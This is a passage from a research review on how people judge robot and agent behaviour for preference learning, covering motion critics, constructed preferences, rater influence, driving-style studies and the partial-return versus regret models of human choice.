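The happy arm therefore moves high with its hand pointing up, while the sad arm stays low and close to its base with its hand drooping. Unexpectedly, reach had almost no weight in the happy cost, even though the actress had reached further out when she acted happy.

Sixty people rated the movements and another 30 ranked them by style. Both the formula and the network expressed the styles much better than ordinary efficient motion did. There was no reliable overall difference between the two. When people had to pick the most expressive version, they favoured the formula for happy and sad, and the network for hesitant.

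For the hesitant style, the formula also included the arm's speed at each point. The formula made the arm start quickly and slow down near the goal, while the network made it start slowly and then speed up. In the cup experiments of Zhou and colleagues, starting fast and then slowing looked most natural, which may be why the formula's movement was less convincing as hesitation.

If these styles were too complex for a formula to capture, the network should have clearly outperformed it. But 16 choices give a network little to learn from, and the formula was based on careful observation of an actress. As with the game agent, a few simple terms worked well after people had studied examples and decided which terms to include.

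### Whether a critic explains anything

A critic can predict people's choices without revealing the reasons for them. MotionCritic's 85% accuracy shows that judges respond to something the simpler measures miss, but the critic could have reached this figure in several ways. It might have learned what normal movement looks like, or it might have learned to detect the faults listed in the annotators' guide. Checking for listed faults is much closer to applying a formula than to comparing movement with remembered examples.

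In *PP-Motion*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a physics simulator to find, for each MotionPercept animation, the nearest movement that a simulated body could perform. The size of the correction measured how physically unrealistic the original was. They then trained a second critic on both this measure and the annotators' choices.

| Critic | Agreement with people's choices | Correlation with physical realism |
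|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.07% | 0.33 |
| PP-Motion | 85.18% | 0.73 |

The two critics' agreement with people differs by about six of the 5,823 test pairs, yet one critic follows physical realism closely and the other only loosely. This is the identification problem again, since we cannot tell from people's choices which critic is closer to what they were judging. In one pair, the annotators preferred a figure that floated and slid its feet over one that the simulator could reproduce more faithfully.

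The two papers also differ on how often MotionCritic agreed with people's choices on the second test set. The original paper reports 81%, while Zhao and colleagues report 68%, which is lower than the original paper's figure for ground contact. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it is unclear how far the critic's advantage extends beyond the kind of animation it was trained on.

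Other work suggests that a critic may measure only familiarity. *EasyTune* (2026) describes a reward model that scored a real recording above a generated animation in 48 of 50 cases, even when it had no description to match them against. The proposed explanation is that the model had trained on real recordings and treated anything else as unfamiliar. This is close to what the examples view claims about people. But familiarity with a particular set of recordings does not guarantee approval. In 120 comparisons in the MotionCritic research, people preferred a generated animation to a recording of a real person 63% of the time and the recording 16% of the time. The recordings had faults, and people may have been comparing both with the better movement they see every day.

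A formula can predict people's judgements very well when they can see the example they are comparing with. In *Quality assessment of 3D human animation*, Rekik, Wuhrer and colleagues (2025) showed 48 people recordings of someone walking or hopping, each beside a copy with a deliberate fault, and asked how badly the copy had been degraded. Seven measured differences between the copy and the original each predicted the ratings only weakly. The correlation was 0.27 for smoothness and 0.44 for joint position, the best of the seven. But a weighted sum of all seven had a correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings of new clips.

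There were only ten new clips, so the exact figure is uncertain, and their faults were of the same six kinds that the formula had been fitted to. Still, the result suggests that people may measure the distance between a movement and an example in a fairly simple way. In ordinary life, people judge a movement without being shown the original, and the hard part to model may be which example they have in mind.

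Researchers can also ask judges for reasons along with their verdicts. For *MotionInsight* (2026), 21 trained annotators scored how objects moved in generated videos and, when something looked wrong, picked the causes from a list of 12. Three people assessed each video, and the final labels include only the causes that all three picked. These labels help show which fault lowered a score, but they cannot capture a reason missing from the list.

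A reward that researchers can inspect may also be good enough for training. In *PhyMotion* (2026), people compared 1,487 pairs of videos, and a generator trained on a structured reward based on the body's movement in three dimensions came first for overall quality. It beat a generator about ten times its size. This does not show that people judge movement by the criteria in the reward.

The most direct test of the examples view would be to change what people have seen. One group could work beside the halting arm for several weeks and another beside a smooth one, before both judge the same clips. If people compare behaviour with remembered examples, the pauses should look more normal to the first group, but if they object to wasted effort, the pauses should look just as wasteful as before.

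## The view that the question and the setting create the criterion

The judge of the cup clips may have no settled standard until someone asks for a verdict, whereas human-like movement, efficiency, readable purpose and resemblance to past examples are all standards a judge could hold beforehand. If asked which arm is more careful, the judge may think about spills and could even choose the arm that keeps stopping. If asked which arm looks better, the same judge may think about grace. The setting could also matter, including who will use the answer and the camera angle, which affects how people judge drone flight. A cost function fitted to the answers would then describe the judge and the questionnaire together, and might fail if either changed.

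### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Psychologists call preferences that people form while answering a question "constructed preferences". Some of the best-known evidence comes from studies of gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had students choose between two bets and later price each one separately. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a poor chance of a large one. In one of these pairs, reported by Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992), the safer bet had a 97% chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet had a 31% chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. On average the two pay almost the same, $3.85 and $3.93.

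Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. No single hidden number for each bet can produce both answers, because the safer bet would have to be worth both more and less than the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic found this pattern across three experiments with 261 students. They explained that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards. Someone who starts at the riskier bet's $16 prize and stops adjusting too soon will overprice that bet. People choosing between two bets don't have the same starting point. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) later replicated the experiment in Las Vegas, because the earlier participants had all been students in a laboratory.

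Robotics researchers also collect both ratings and paired choices, and usually treat them as evidence of the same cost function. If people judge movement the way they judge bets, they could choose the smooth clip and still rate the halting one higher. In 11% of robot comparisons, evaluators' preferences did not match their own scores, which looks similar. But the evaluators were not necessarily inconsistent, because the scores measured progress on the task, while the preferences could be based on anything.

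### Feedback as an answer to a survey

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that preference learning for language models is partly survey research, because developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements, and partly content moderation, because the result determines what a model may say. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or merge them into one answer. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that this practice falls short of survey standards in several ways, including construct validity, which is whether a question measures what its designers intend. They also conclude that developers do not properly define whose opinions they are sampling.

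Survey researchers would also want to know how often raters agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on learning from human feedback, most of which did not report rater agreement in their methods.

Instructions can shape judgements of movement too. The critic trained on choices between animated figures may have partly learned the dislikes of the people who wrote the annotators' guide.

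A rater's answer may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several possibilities. Sometimes people answer without having an opinion, as in a 1964 study of political attitudes in which people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Sometimes they have several relevant considerations, and their answer depends on which comes to mind first. Raters can also understand a question differently, so that one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Checking each rater's consistency would not reveal this last problem, because each could answer the same way every time.

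Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much inconsistency matters in two sets of ratings collected for language models. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also change some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another. Judging a robot arm that jolts to a halt may be closer to that case than to judging whether a prompt is harmful.

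### Three attempts to change the judges' rule

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could shift people's judgements towards a rule the researchers had chosen. Participants learned a simple game in which a van drives around a grid. Each move loses a point or two, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50, and hitting a sheep loses 50. They then compared pairs of clips, each up to three moves long.

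The researchers wanted some participants to judge by partial return, the points collected within the clip, and others by regret, how far the moves fell short of the best available. A van that turns away from its destination to collect a coin can do well by the first rule and badly by the second. They tried three interventions:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use it.
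- They taught participants to calculate one of the two quantities and choose by it, with practice and feedback.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, which path reflected better decision-making.

The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended rule. In the third pair of rows, participants learned the rule in the van game and then judged clips from a different game.

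| Intervention | Intended rule | People with / without it | Match without it | Match with it | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 49% | 75% | Yes |
| Displaying the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 56% | 76% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 54% | 76% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 69% | 75% | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60% | 86% | Yes |
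| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 73% | 73% | No |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 55% | 65% | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 70% | 69% | No |

Displaying the quantity had a large effect, but developers could not do this in practice because they would need to know the reward function they were trying to learn. Changing the question takes no extra effort, and it moved people about ten percentage points towards partial return.

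The results of the smaller experiments call for some caution. The significance tests treated each choice as independent evidence, although nine or ten people made the 400 to 500 choices in each group. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 participants in the question experiment.

The training results are also hard to interpret as a change in what looked right to people. After the training, the question named the quantity, for example by asking which path had the highest score so far, so participants may just have been doing the sum they were asked to do. People can evidently apply a rule they only partly accept, since those trained on partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed with the rule, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

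### Why training did not fully carry over

The new game had a spaceship instead of a van and different points for most events. People trained on partial return applied the rule there even more consistently than others had in the original game. People trained on regret matched their rule no more often than people without that training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. Partial return only requires adding up points, while regret also requires working out the best possible score from where the van or spaceship ends up. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also rated their ability to calculate the quantity lower (4.6 against 6.0), although they agreed with their rule more.

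But 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, so fatigue may not be the whole explanation. People without training already matched regret 73% of the time in the new game, and even training and testing in the same game had raised the match only to 75%. The training may have had little left to change.

Changing the question had less predictable effects when the game involved chance. In another experiment, with ten people in each group, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping that people would consider where the van ended up as well as the points it collected. Instead, the question moved people's choices significantly towards regret, a criterion based on the decision to enter a tunnel, regardless of the luck that follows. Asking directly about decision-making had no significant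 effect. So wording can change the criterion, but researchers may not be able to predict how.

In the game without tunnels, rewards learned from answers to the two leading questions produced near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from answers to the neutral question. This was true even for the question about decision-making, which had not detectably changed how well people's choices matched regret.

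### Judges who want to teach the agent

People who compare clips for preference learning usually know that their answers will train something. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether this knowledge changes what people do. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from another person.

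In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 people heard nothing about training. The first group rejected significantly more offers of $3 or less. They might have done this to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected low offers about as often as the people who expected to face their own AI, and both groups rejected them more often than people who were not training an AI.

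Rejecting a $3 offer cost participants no more than 15 cents, because they received 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round. Only those training an AI saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, so some of the difference could have come from feeling watched.

Later experiments found that the change can persist after the training ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. When participants returned to play, knowing that their responses would no longer train anything, those who had previously trained an AI still behaved differently. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit.

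People do not seem to work out carefully what their answers will teach an AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and could have taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. The participants still rejected unfair offers, so Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

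None of these experiments involved judging movement, but the same thing could happen with the cup clips. Someone who wants robots to be careful might choose a slow arm over a brisk one that looks better to them. A developer might welcome that answer, because it shows how the person wants the robot to behave. A researcher who wanted to know which movement looked right would get the wrong cost function, and telling the judge that training had finished would not correct it if the habit persisted.

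### The case for a stable criterion

The high agreement between annotators who compared animated figures supports the idea of a stable criterion but does not prove it, because people can also agree closely when the same question leads them to construct the same answer. The students who priced bets, for example, tended to reverse their preferences in the same direction. Reactions that occur without any question, such as newborns' longer looks at unnatural motion, are harder to explain this way, but they may not involve approval or disapproval.

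A stronger reply is that an intervention can change how people express a value without changing the value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues interpret their results this way. Participants had learned what everything in the game was worth, and the interventions changed only how they used that knowledge to compare clips. The van's prospects at the end of a clip influenced their choices whichever question they answered. A similar reply applies to the ultimatum game, because a person can have one stable view about which offers to accept and another about what an AI should learn.

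But the researchers taught participants the value of each event, so the van experiments cannot show whether people bring stable values of their own to a robot they have never seen. Both accounts can also explain why people answer differently when asked which arm is more careful and which looks better, since the two questions may mean different things.

A better test would be to ask the same people two equivalent questions on different days. If the criterion is stable, weights fitted to a person's answers to one question should predict their answers to the other. If people construct the criterion each time, the weights should change with the wording or the day. The van experiments could not test this, because each participant was asked only one question about the clips.

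Even without a change in wording, repeated choices would help show whether a judge's criterion is constant or varies between sessions. Suppose a judge sees many pairs of clips in which one arm is smooth but slow and the other is halting but quick, and chooses the smooth arm half the time. The judge might always give smoothness and speed equal weight, or might pick one of the two at random at the start of each session and then choose accordingly 88% of the time. In the first case, any two choices should match 50% of the time. In the second, two choices from the same session should match 79% of the time, and two from different sessions only 50%. The clips would need to be closely balanced, because both kinds of judge would always reject an arm with an obvious fault.

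## Whether people want agents to act as people do

People who judge a robot by comparing its movements with their own, or with those of people they have watched, should approve most when it behaves as a person would. But someone who hands a job to a machine may want it done more carefully, faster or more exactly than they would do it themselves. Much of the evidence comes from driving, because drivers have measurable habits and a simulator can play a person's own driving back to them.

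### Riding in a copy of one's own driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive 9.6 miles of simulated road, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a second session, each student rode as a passenger in four cars on parts of the same route. One car repeated the student's own driving, and another repeated a different student's. The other two followed an aggressive and a defensive drive that the researchers had recorded.

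The researchers did not tell the students that one car drove like them. They also changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out some of the swerving, because people in a pilot had recognised their own struggles with the simulator's steering and brakes.

Basu and colleagues measured each driving style using features such as distance to the car in front, how early the driver braked before a junction, and turning speed. They put these on a common scale, with higher values meaning more cautious driving, and averaged them into a defensiveness score. Thirteen of the 15 students scored between the aggressive car and the defensive one.

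After each task, the students rated how much they would like to use each car every day and how similar it was to their own driving. They preferred cars that drove significantly more defensively than they did. However, only nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on any task, and the difference was significant on just two of the four tasks. On a lane-changing task, they preferred less defensive driving than their own, because several had left more room than even the defensive car did. One student complained that a car had left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably", without realising that the car was repeating the student's own driving.

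Depending on the task, 80% to 93% of the students preferred the car they thought drove most like them. The defensiveness scores of the car they preferred and the car they thought was most like them correlated at 0.86. But 46% to 67% were wrong about which car drove like them, and their supposed and actual styles correlated at only 0.40. They did know something about their own driving, since about 75% would have been wrong if they had guessed at random.

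Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But someone who enjoys a ride and thinks of themselves as a good driver may instead infer that the car drives like them. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, so the correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study also could not show how much more caution people wanted, because they had only four cars to choose from. On one task, the defensive car scored 1.3. A student who scored 0 but whose ideal was 0.7 would have found that car slightly closer to the ideal than their own driving, and so would have seemed to want nearly twice as much extra caution as they did.

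### Other people's driving and machines' driving

In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a driving simulator that reproduces the car's motion. They secretly recorded how 32 people steered along a winding country road, then drove them along it in four styles. The passive and sporty styles were based on the cautious and bold ends of real human driving. The third style kept to the middle of the lane, which people rarely do because they cut corners and drift. The fourth repeated the participant's own steering. The simulator controlled the speed throughout, even when participants steered.

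| Average rating | Passive | Middle of lane | Own steering | Sporty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (out of 10) | 8.40 | 7.92 | 7.06 | 5.80 |
| Satisfaction (out of 10) | 8.34 | 7.94 | 6.96 | 5.73 |
| Naturalness (out of 10) | 8.44 | 8.01 | 7.98 | 6.84 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.89 | 3.55 | 3.04 |

People rated the passive car significantly higher than their own steering for comfort, satisfaction and trust, but not for naturalness. They also rated the car that kept to the middle of the lane significantly more reliable than the copy of their own steering, so its unusual steering did not count against it.

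Part of the reason may be that people objected to unsteady driving in the copies rather than to their own style. Many participants had little experience of simulators, and their recordings would have included any wobbles, while a program steered the other three cars.

In the final survey, only 18% of participants said they had clearly recognised their own driving, and 23% had seen no similarity at all. The passive car moved about 22 cm away from the middle of the lane to give oncoming trucks more room, while the sporty car and the middle-of-lane car hardly moved over. Only 15% of participants clearly noticed any difference in how the cars reacted. Yet trucks made participants significantly less relaxed in every car except the passive one, which suggests that they responded to the extra room without noticing it.

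In Peng, Merat and colleagues' *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), twenty-four people compared recordings of a cautious and an aggressive human driver with the driving of a neural network trained on ten people's driving. Peng and colleagues conclude that both human styles felt more comfortable and natural than the network. But in the ratings people gave after a whole drive, only the cautious driver was significantly more comfortable than the network, and it was also significantly more comfortable than the aggressive driver. Caution seems to have mattered at least as much to comfort as whether a human was driving.

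Earlier findings are mixed on whether people prefer their own driving style. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. The older drivers may have wanted the car to drive as they would if age had not slowed them down. A general wish for more caution cannot explain their choice.

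### Trust, traffic and being in a hurry

How closely people want an automated car to match their own driving also depends on how much they trust it. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, gave 103 people written descriptions of journeys with different roads, weather and traffic. For each one, they stated how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On average, they wanted the car to go slightly slower. The difference was largest among people who trusted automated cars least, and almost disappeared among those who trusted them most.

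Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian surveyed 352 people and found a similar pattern, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021). Most people wanted a self-driving car to drive like them but less aggressively, while those who trusted the technology wanted it to drive as they do. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study, also found that preferences depended on trust, as well as on the traffic situation and how aggressively the car drove.

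The situation can change how people respond to the same driving style. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), a pedestrian made no difference to passengers' comfort when the car drove calmly, but made them very uncomfortable when it drove more dynamically. Some passengers said they trusted the calm car more after seeing it brake in good time.

Paying passengers may be in a hurry, unlike volunteers in a simulator. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used driverless taxis in Chinese cities. Some felt safer than with a human driver because the cars obeyed the law and never lost their temper. But passengers complained that the cars gave way too readily, so other drivers cut in and the cars had to brake hard. One said an ordinary taxi would make an illegal U-turn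 where the driverless one went another kilometre to find a legal place. This passenger wanted a choice of driving modes, such as a faster one for people in a hurry and a smoother one for elderly or pregnant passengers.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has changed its cars' behaviour for a similar reason. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company tried to make them "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupted traffic in San Francisco. A frequent passenger who used to avoid taking them downtown now happily takes them there. A pedestrian preferred the old behaviour, after a car started accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. Another resident admitted to rolling slowly through stop signs when it was safe, but did not entirely trust a Waymo to judge that risk. (Waymo says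 that its cars are designed to stop fully.) These are only a few people's reactions, but the last one shows how someone can accept a habit in themselves and object to it in a machine because they trust its judgement less.

### Disagreement about what is natural

Driving studies often ask about comfort, naturalness and preference. In *Defining Preferred and Natural Robot Motions in Immersive Telepresence*, Mimnaugh, Lozano and colleagues (2021) tested how closely these three are related for a robot's motion. Thirty-six people in headsets saw a virtual museum from the viewpoint of a robot moving through it. On two of the three paths, the robot travelled in straight lines and turned on the spot. The third was a smooth curve from a planning method that earlier research had described as producing human-like paths.

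Participants chose the path they preferred, the most comfortable one and the most natural one, defined as how they would have moved if they had been in control. They chose the straight-line paths as preferred and as most natural more often than the smooth, supposedly human-like path, so the smooth path was not the one most people said they would have taken.

Preference was strongly associated with both comfort and naturalness, but comfort and naturalness were not strongly associated with each other, so people seem to have had two partly separate reasons for preferring a path. Comfort depended mainly on the path's turns, which can nauseate people wearing a headset.

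Even with the same definition, people disagreed about what made a path natural. Fifteen comments were about how the robot turned, 13 about its distance from walls and objects, and 15 about the route as a whole. One person liked a path that brought them closer to the exhibits and resembled a museum visitor's hesitation, although hesitation had made the cup-carrying arm look less natural. Another found it more natural to go straight down a corridor.

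### Human-like robots and the uncanny valley

People who say they like human-like robots do not necessarily trust them much more. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, 21 people who had judged a robot's handwriting rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. Agreement averaged 3.76 for preferring human-like behaviour, but 3.24 for trust. They also said that the position and order of the strokes had influenced their judgements of human-likeness more than speed had. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of research on humanoid robots, reports that a human-like appearance does not consistently make people's trust match a robot's reliability.

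Movement can make a robot more appealing even if the robot does not have a human shape. *ELEGNT* (2025) compared movements that only carried out a task with movements that were also meant to be expressive. The expressive robot averaged 56 out of 100 across the ratings, compared with 29 for the functional one. People rated the expressive robot as more human-like, intelligent and engaging, and were more willing to interact with it. But a robot can be expressive without moving like a person. The ratings also differed most on how much character the robot seemed to have, which is close to what the expressive movements were designed to add.

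Making a robot more human-like might also put people off. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, until they are almost human and start to seem eerie. He called this drop in warmth the uncanny valley and expected it to be deeper for robots that move.

Participants in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) rated how comfortable they would feel in a shop with different kinds of staff. The average was 3.92 for an imperfectly human-like robot, 5.35 for a perfectly human-like one and 9.11 for a person. Comfort rose with human-likeness across the three, which is compatible with an uncanny valley but does not show one. Showing the valley's dip would also require a plainly mechanical robot that people were more comfortable with than the imperfect one. The question was also about human-likeness in general, not movement.

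Researchers could look for the valley in movement alone by keeping a robot's body the same and varying only its motion. They could blend human with constant-speed motion, as Cook, Saygin and colleagues did with an animated hand, and ask people how much they liked each blend. There would be a valley if people liked the nearly human blends less than both the fully human and the fully constant-speed motion.

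### What I do, what I think I do and what I want

A judge could compare a machine with what they actually do, what they think they do, or what they want from a machine acting for them. Most studies measure only some of these:

| Study | What people do | What they think they do | What they want from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | Recorded driving | Rated each car's similarity | Rated preference for everyday use |
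| Haselberger and colleagues | Recorded steering | Said whether they recognised it | Rated comfort, satisfaction and trust |
| Peng and colleagues | Not measured | Rated closeness to their own driving | Rated comfort |
| Delmas and colleagues | Not measured | Stated their own speed | Stated the car's ideal speed |
| Mimnaugh and colleagues | Not measured | Chose the path closest to how they would move | Chose a preferred path |

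The two studies that recorded people's driving are both evidence that people do not simply approve of what they do themselves. When engineers infer a cost function from demonstrations of someone's driving, the car may therefore learn habits that the same person dislikes as a passenger. But the passive car that Haselberger and colleagues' participants liked was based on cautious human drivers, so the studies do not show that people reject human behaviour in general.

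It is also unclear whether people want extra caution from machines in particular. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred to go slower whenever they were not in control, so they might want the same caution from a human chauffeur.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by recording each person's driving, removing the wobbles, and producing versions ranging from much more cautious to much bolder. Passengers would rate the same rides after being told that either a person or a machine was driving. If they wanted more caution only from the machine, they would be applying a special standard to machines. If they wanted it from both, the more likely reason would be that they were passengers.

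The researchers could also tell some passengers, falsely, that a stranger's driving was their own. If this made them like the ride more, then believing that a car drives like them leads people to approve of it. If it made no difference, the students in Basu and colleagues' study probably liked a car first and then decided that it drove like them.

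## Whether people judge results or the quality of decisions

Most clips end before the agent has finished its task. For example, one one-second clip of the cup delivery might show the arm bringing the cup closer to the person, while another shows it standing still. A judge who considers only the time lost during the clip should rate both equally, but a judge who considers how well the arm used that time should prefer the clip in which it moved.

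### Partial return and regret

Partial return is the sum of the rewards within a segment:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

where r₁ is the reward for the first step and T is the number of steps. Most preference learning assumes that judges compare clips by this sum.

Regret also depends on where the segment starts and ends. Let V*(s) be the most reward an agent could still collect from state s if it made the best decisions from then on. In a task without chance,

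regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

The expression in brackets is the best total the agent can still reach after its actions in the segment. Regret is how far this falls short of the best total it could have reached from the start. A segment of perfect decisions has a regret of 0, and every mistake raises it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, illustrate the difference with a task in which every step costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. If the agent starts 10 steps from the goal, the sums are as follows:

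| Clip | Partial return | Steps still to go | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 8 | −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | 12 | −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4 |

The regret for moving away is 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. With the logistic choice rule, partial return predicts that judges will pick the better clip 50% of the time, and regret predicts 98%.

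Partial return can even rank the worse driver higher. Knox and colleagues describe two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the scraped car loses reward during its clip, so partial return ranks it lower. Regret ranks it higher, because it did as well as it could from a bad position.

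Regret is closely related to the efficiency view. If the rewards are all costs, regret equals the extra cost in Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model, which is how much longer or harder the path so far makes the whole journey. Regret and partial return rank complete attempts the same way when the attempts start from the same place in a deterministic task, since no future is left to consider. Their rankings differ for clips that stop early, which preference learning often uses.

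### The delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which rule describes people better by recruiting 143 online workers for the van game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used. They presented the points as dollars and told participants to make as much money as possible. Participants first drove the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips and could answer that two clips were equally good. Each clip was up to three moves long.

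The researchers removed 58 people because of their answers to a survey about the game, and another 35 who had preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. This left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

Knox and colleagues measured each rule by its prediction loss, the average of −log(probability the rule gave to the person's answer), where lower is better. The last column below shows the loss as a typical probability (the geometric mean).

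| Rule | Prediction loss | Typical probability given to people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |

Regret predicted people's answers modestly better than partial return did, but both were much closer to guessing than to certainty. The scale makes the rules look somewhat worse than they are, because an answer of "same" counts half for each clip and even a perfect rule cannot score below 0.69 on such an answer. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules disagreed, so the gap between the rules could be different for clips chosen at random.

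A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position had improved more, with a correlation of about 0.3, so they were responding to something that partial return leaves out.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a rule that could give any weight to the value of the starting position, the reward within the clip and the value of the final position. Its loss was 0.55. The table shows the weights, scaled so that the reward within the clip has a weight of 1.

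| | Starting position | Reward within the clip | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the points it had just collected. But they adjusted for its starting position only about half as much as regret requires, so they partly credited the van for starting somewhere good.

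Later data support this. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that people in their comparison groups, whom nobody tried to influence, naturally tended to follow regret.

These judges all knew what each event was worth, whereas someone watching an unfamiliar robot must also decide what matters. Regret also assumes that judges can recognise the best decisions. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route would often be hard to find, which may have limited how well regret fitted the judgements.

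### Why partial return can miss the goal

Knox and colleagues' second argument for regret is about how much choices can reveal. Suppose again that every step has a reward of -1 and the task ends at the destination. Adding 2 to the reward for every step makes it +1. The partial return of any three-step clip rises by 6, so the difference between two such clips stays the same, as does the predicted choice. But the best plan is now to keep driving and never arrive. If judges follow partial return, their choices between clips of equal length cannot show whether the agent should hurry to the destination or avoid it.

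Regret does not have this problem, because the change in reward also changes which decisions are best. Partial return can avoid the problem if some clips end early and researchers assume that everything after the end is worth zero. The more favourable result of Skalse and colleagues relies on the same assumption. Knox and colleagues doubt that judges always make this assumption, since finishing one job may free an agent to start another.

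When outcomes depend on chance, judgments based on partial return may not reveal which action is better. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. With either prize, a perfectly consistent judge who follows partial return prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so these preferences don't reveal whether the agent should gamble. A consistent judge who follows regret prefers the gamble, whether it wins or loses, if the prize is 11, and prefers playing safe if it is 9. The choices of a less consistent judge who follows partial return could also reveal the answer, but only if the judge's errors follow the logistic rule.

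Knox and colleagues prove that if judges choose by regret, unlimited choices between all possible clips are always enough to identify the best decisions. Clips without mistakes all have a regret of zero, so they rank highest. This is a good reason to want judges to use regret, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### The future the judge expects

Judges often don't know the best decision. A casual chess viewer may prefer a clip in which a player captures the queen because they think it will lead to a win, even if a stronger player would see that it loses. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a rule that allows for such mistakes:

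bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end).

Here V is the judge's own estimate of the reward still to come. It can be wrong.

In their example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps that seem to bring the robot closer to the treasure. Partial return favours the single step because it incurs a smaller penalty. Under bootstrapped return, two judges who both want the robot to find the treasure quickly can choose differently, because the choice depends on what they believe about the grid. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the two steps, while someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer the single step.

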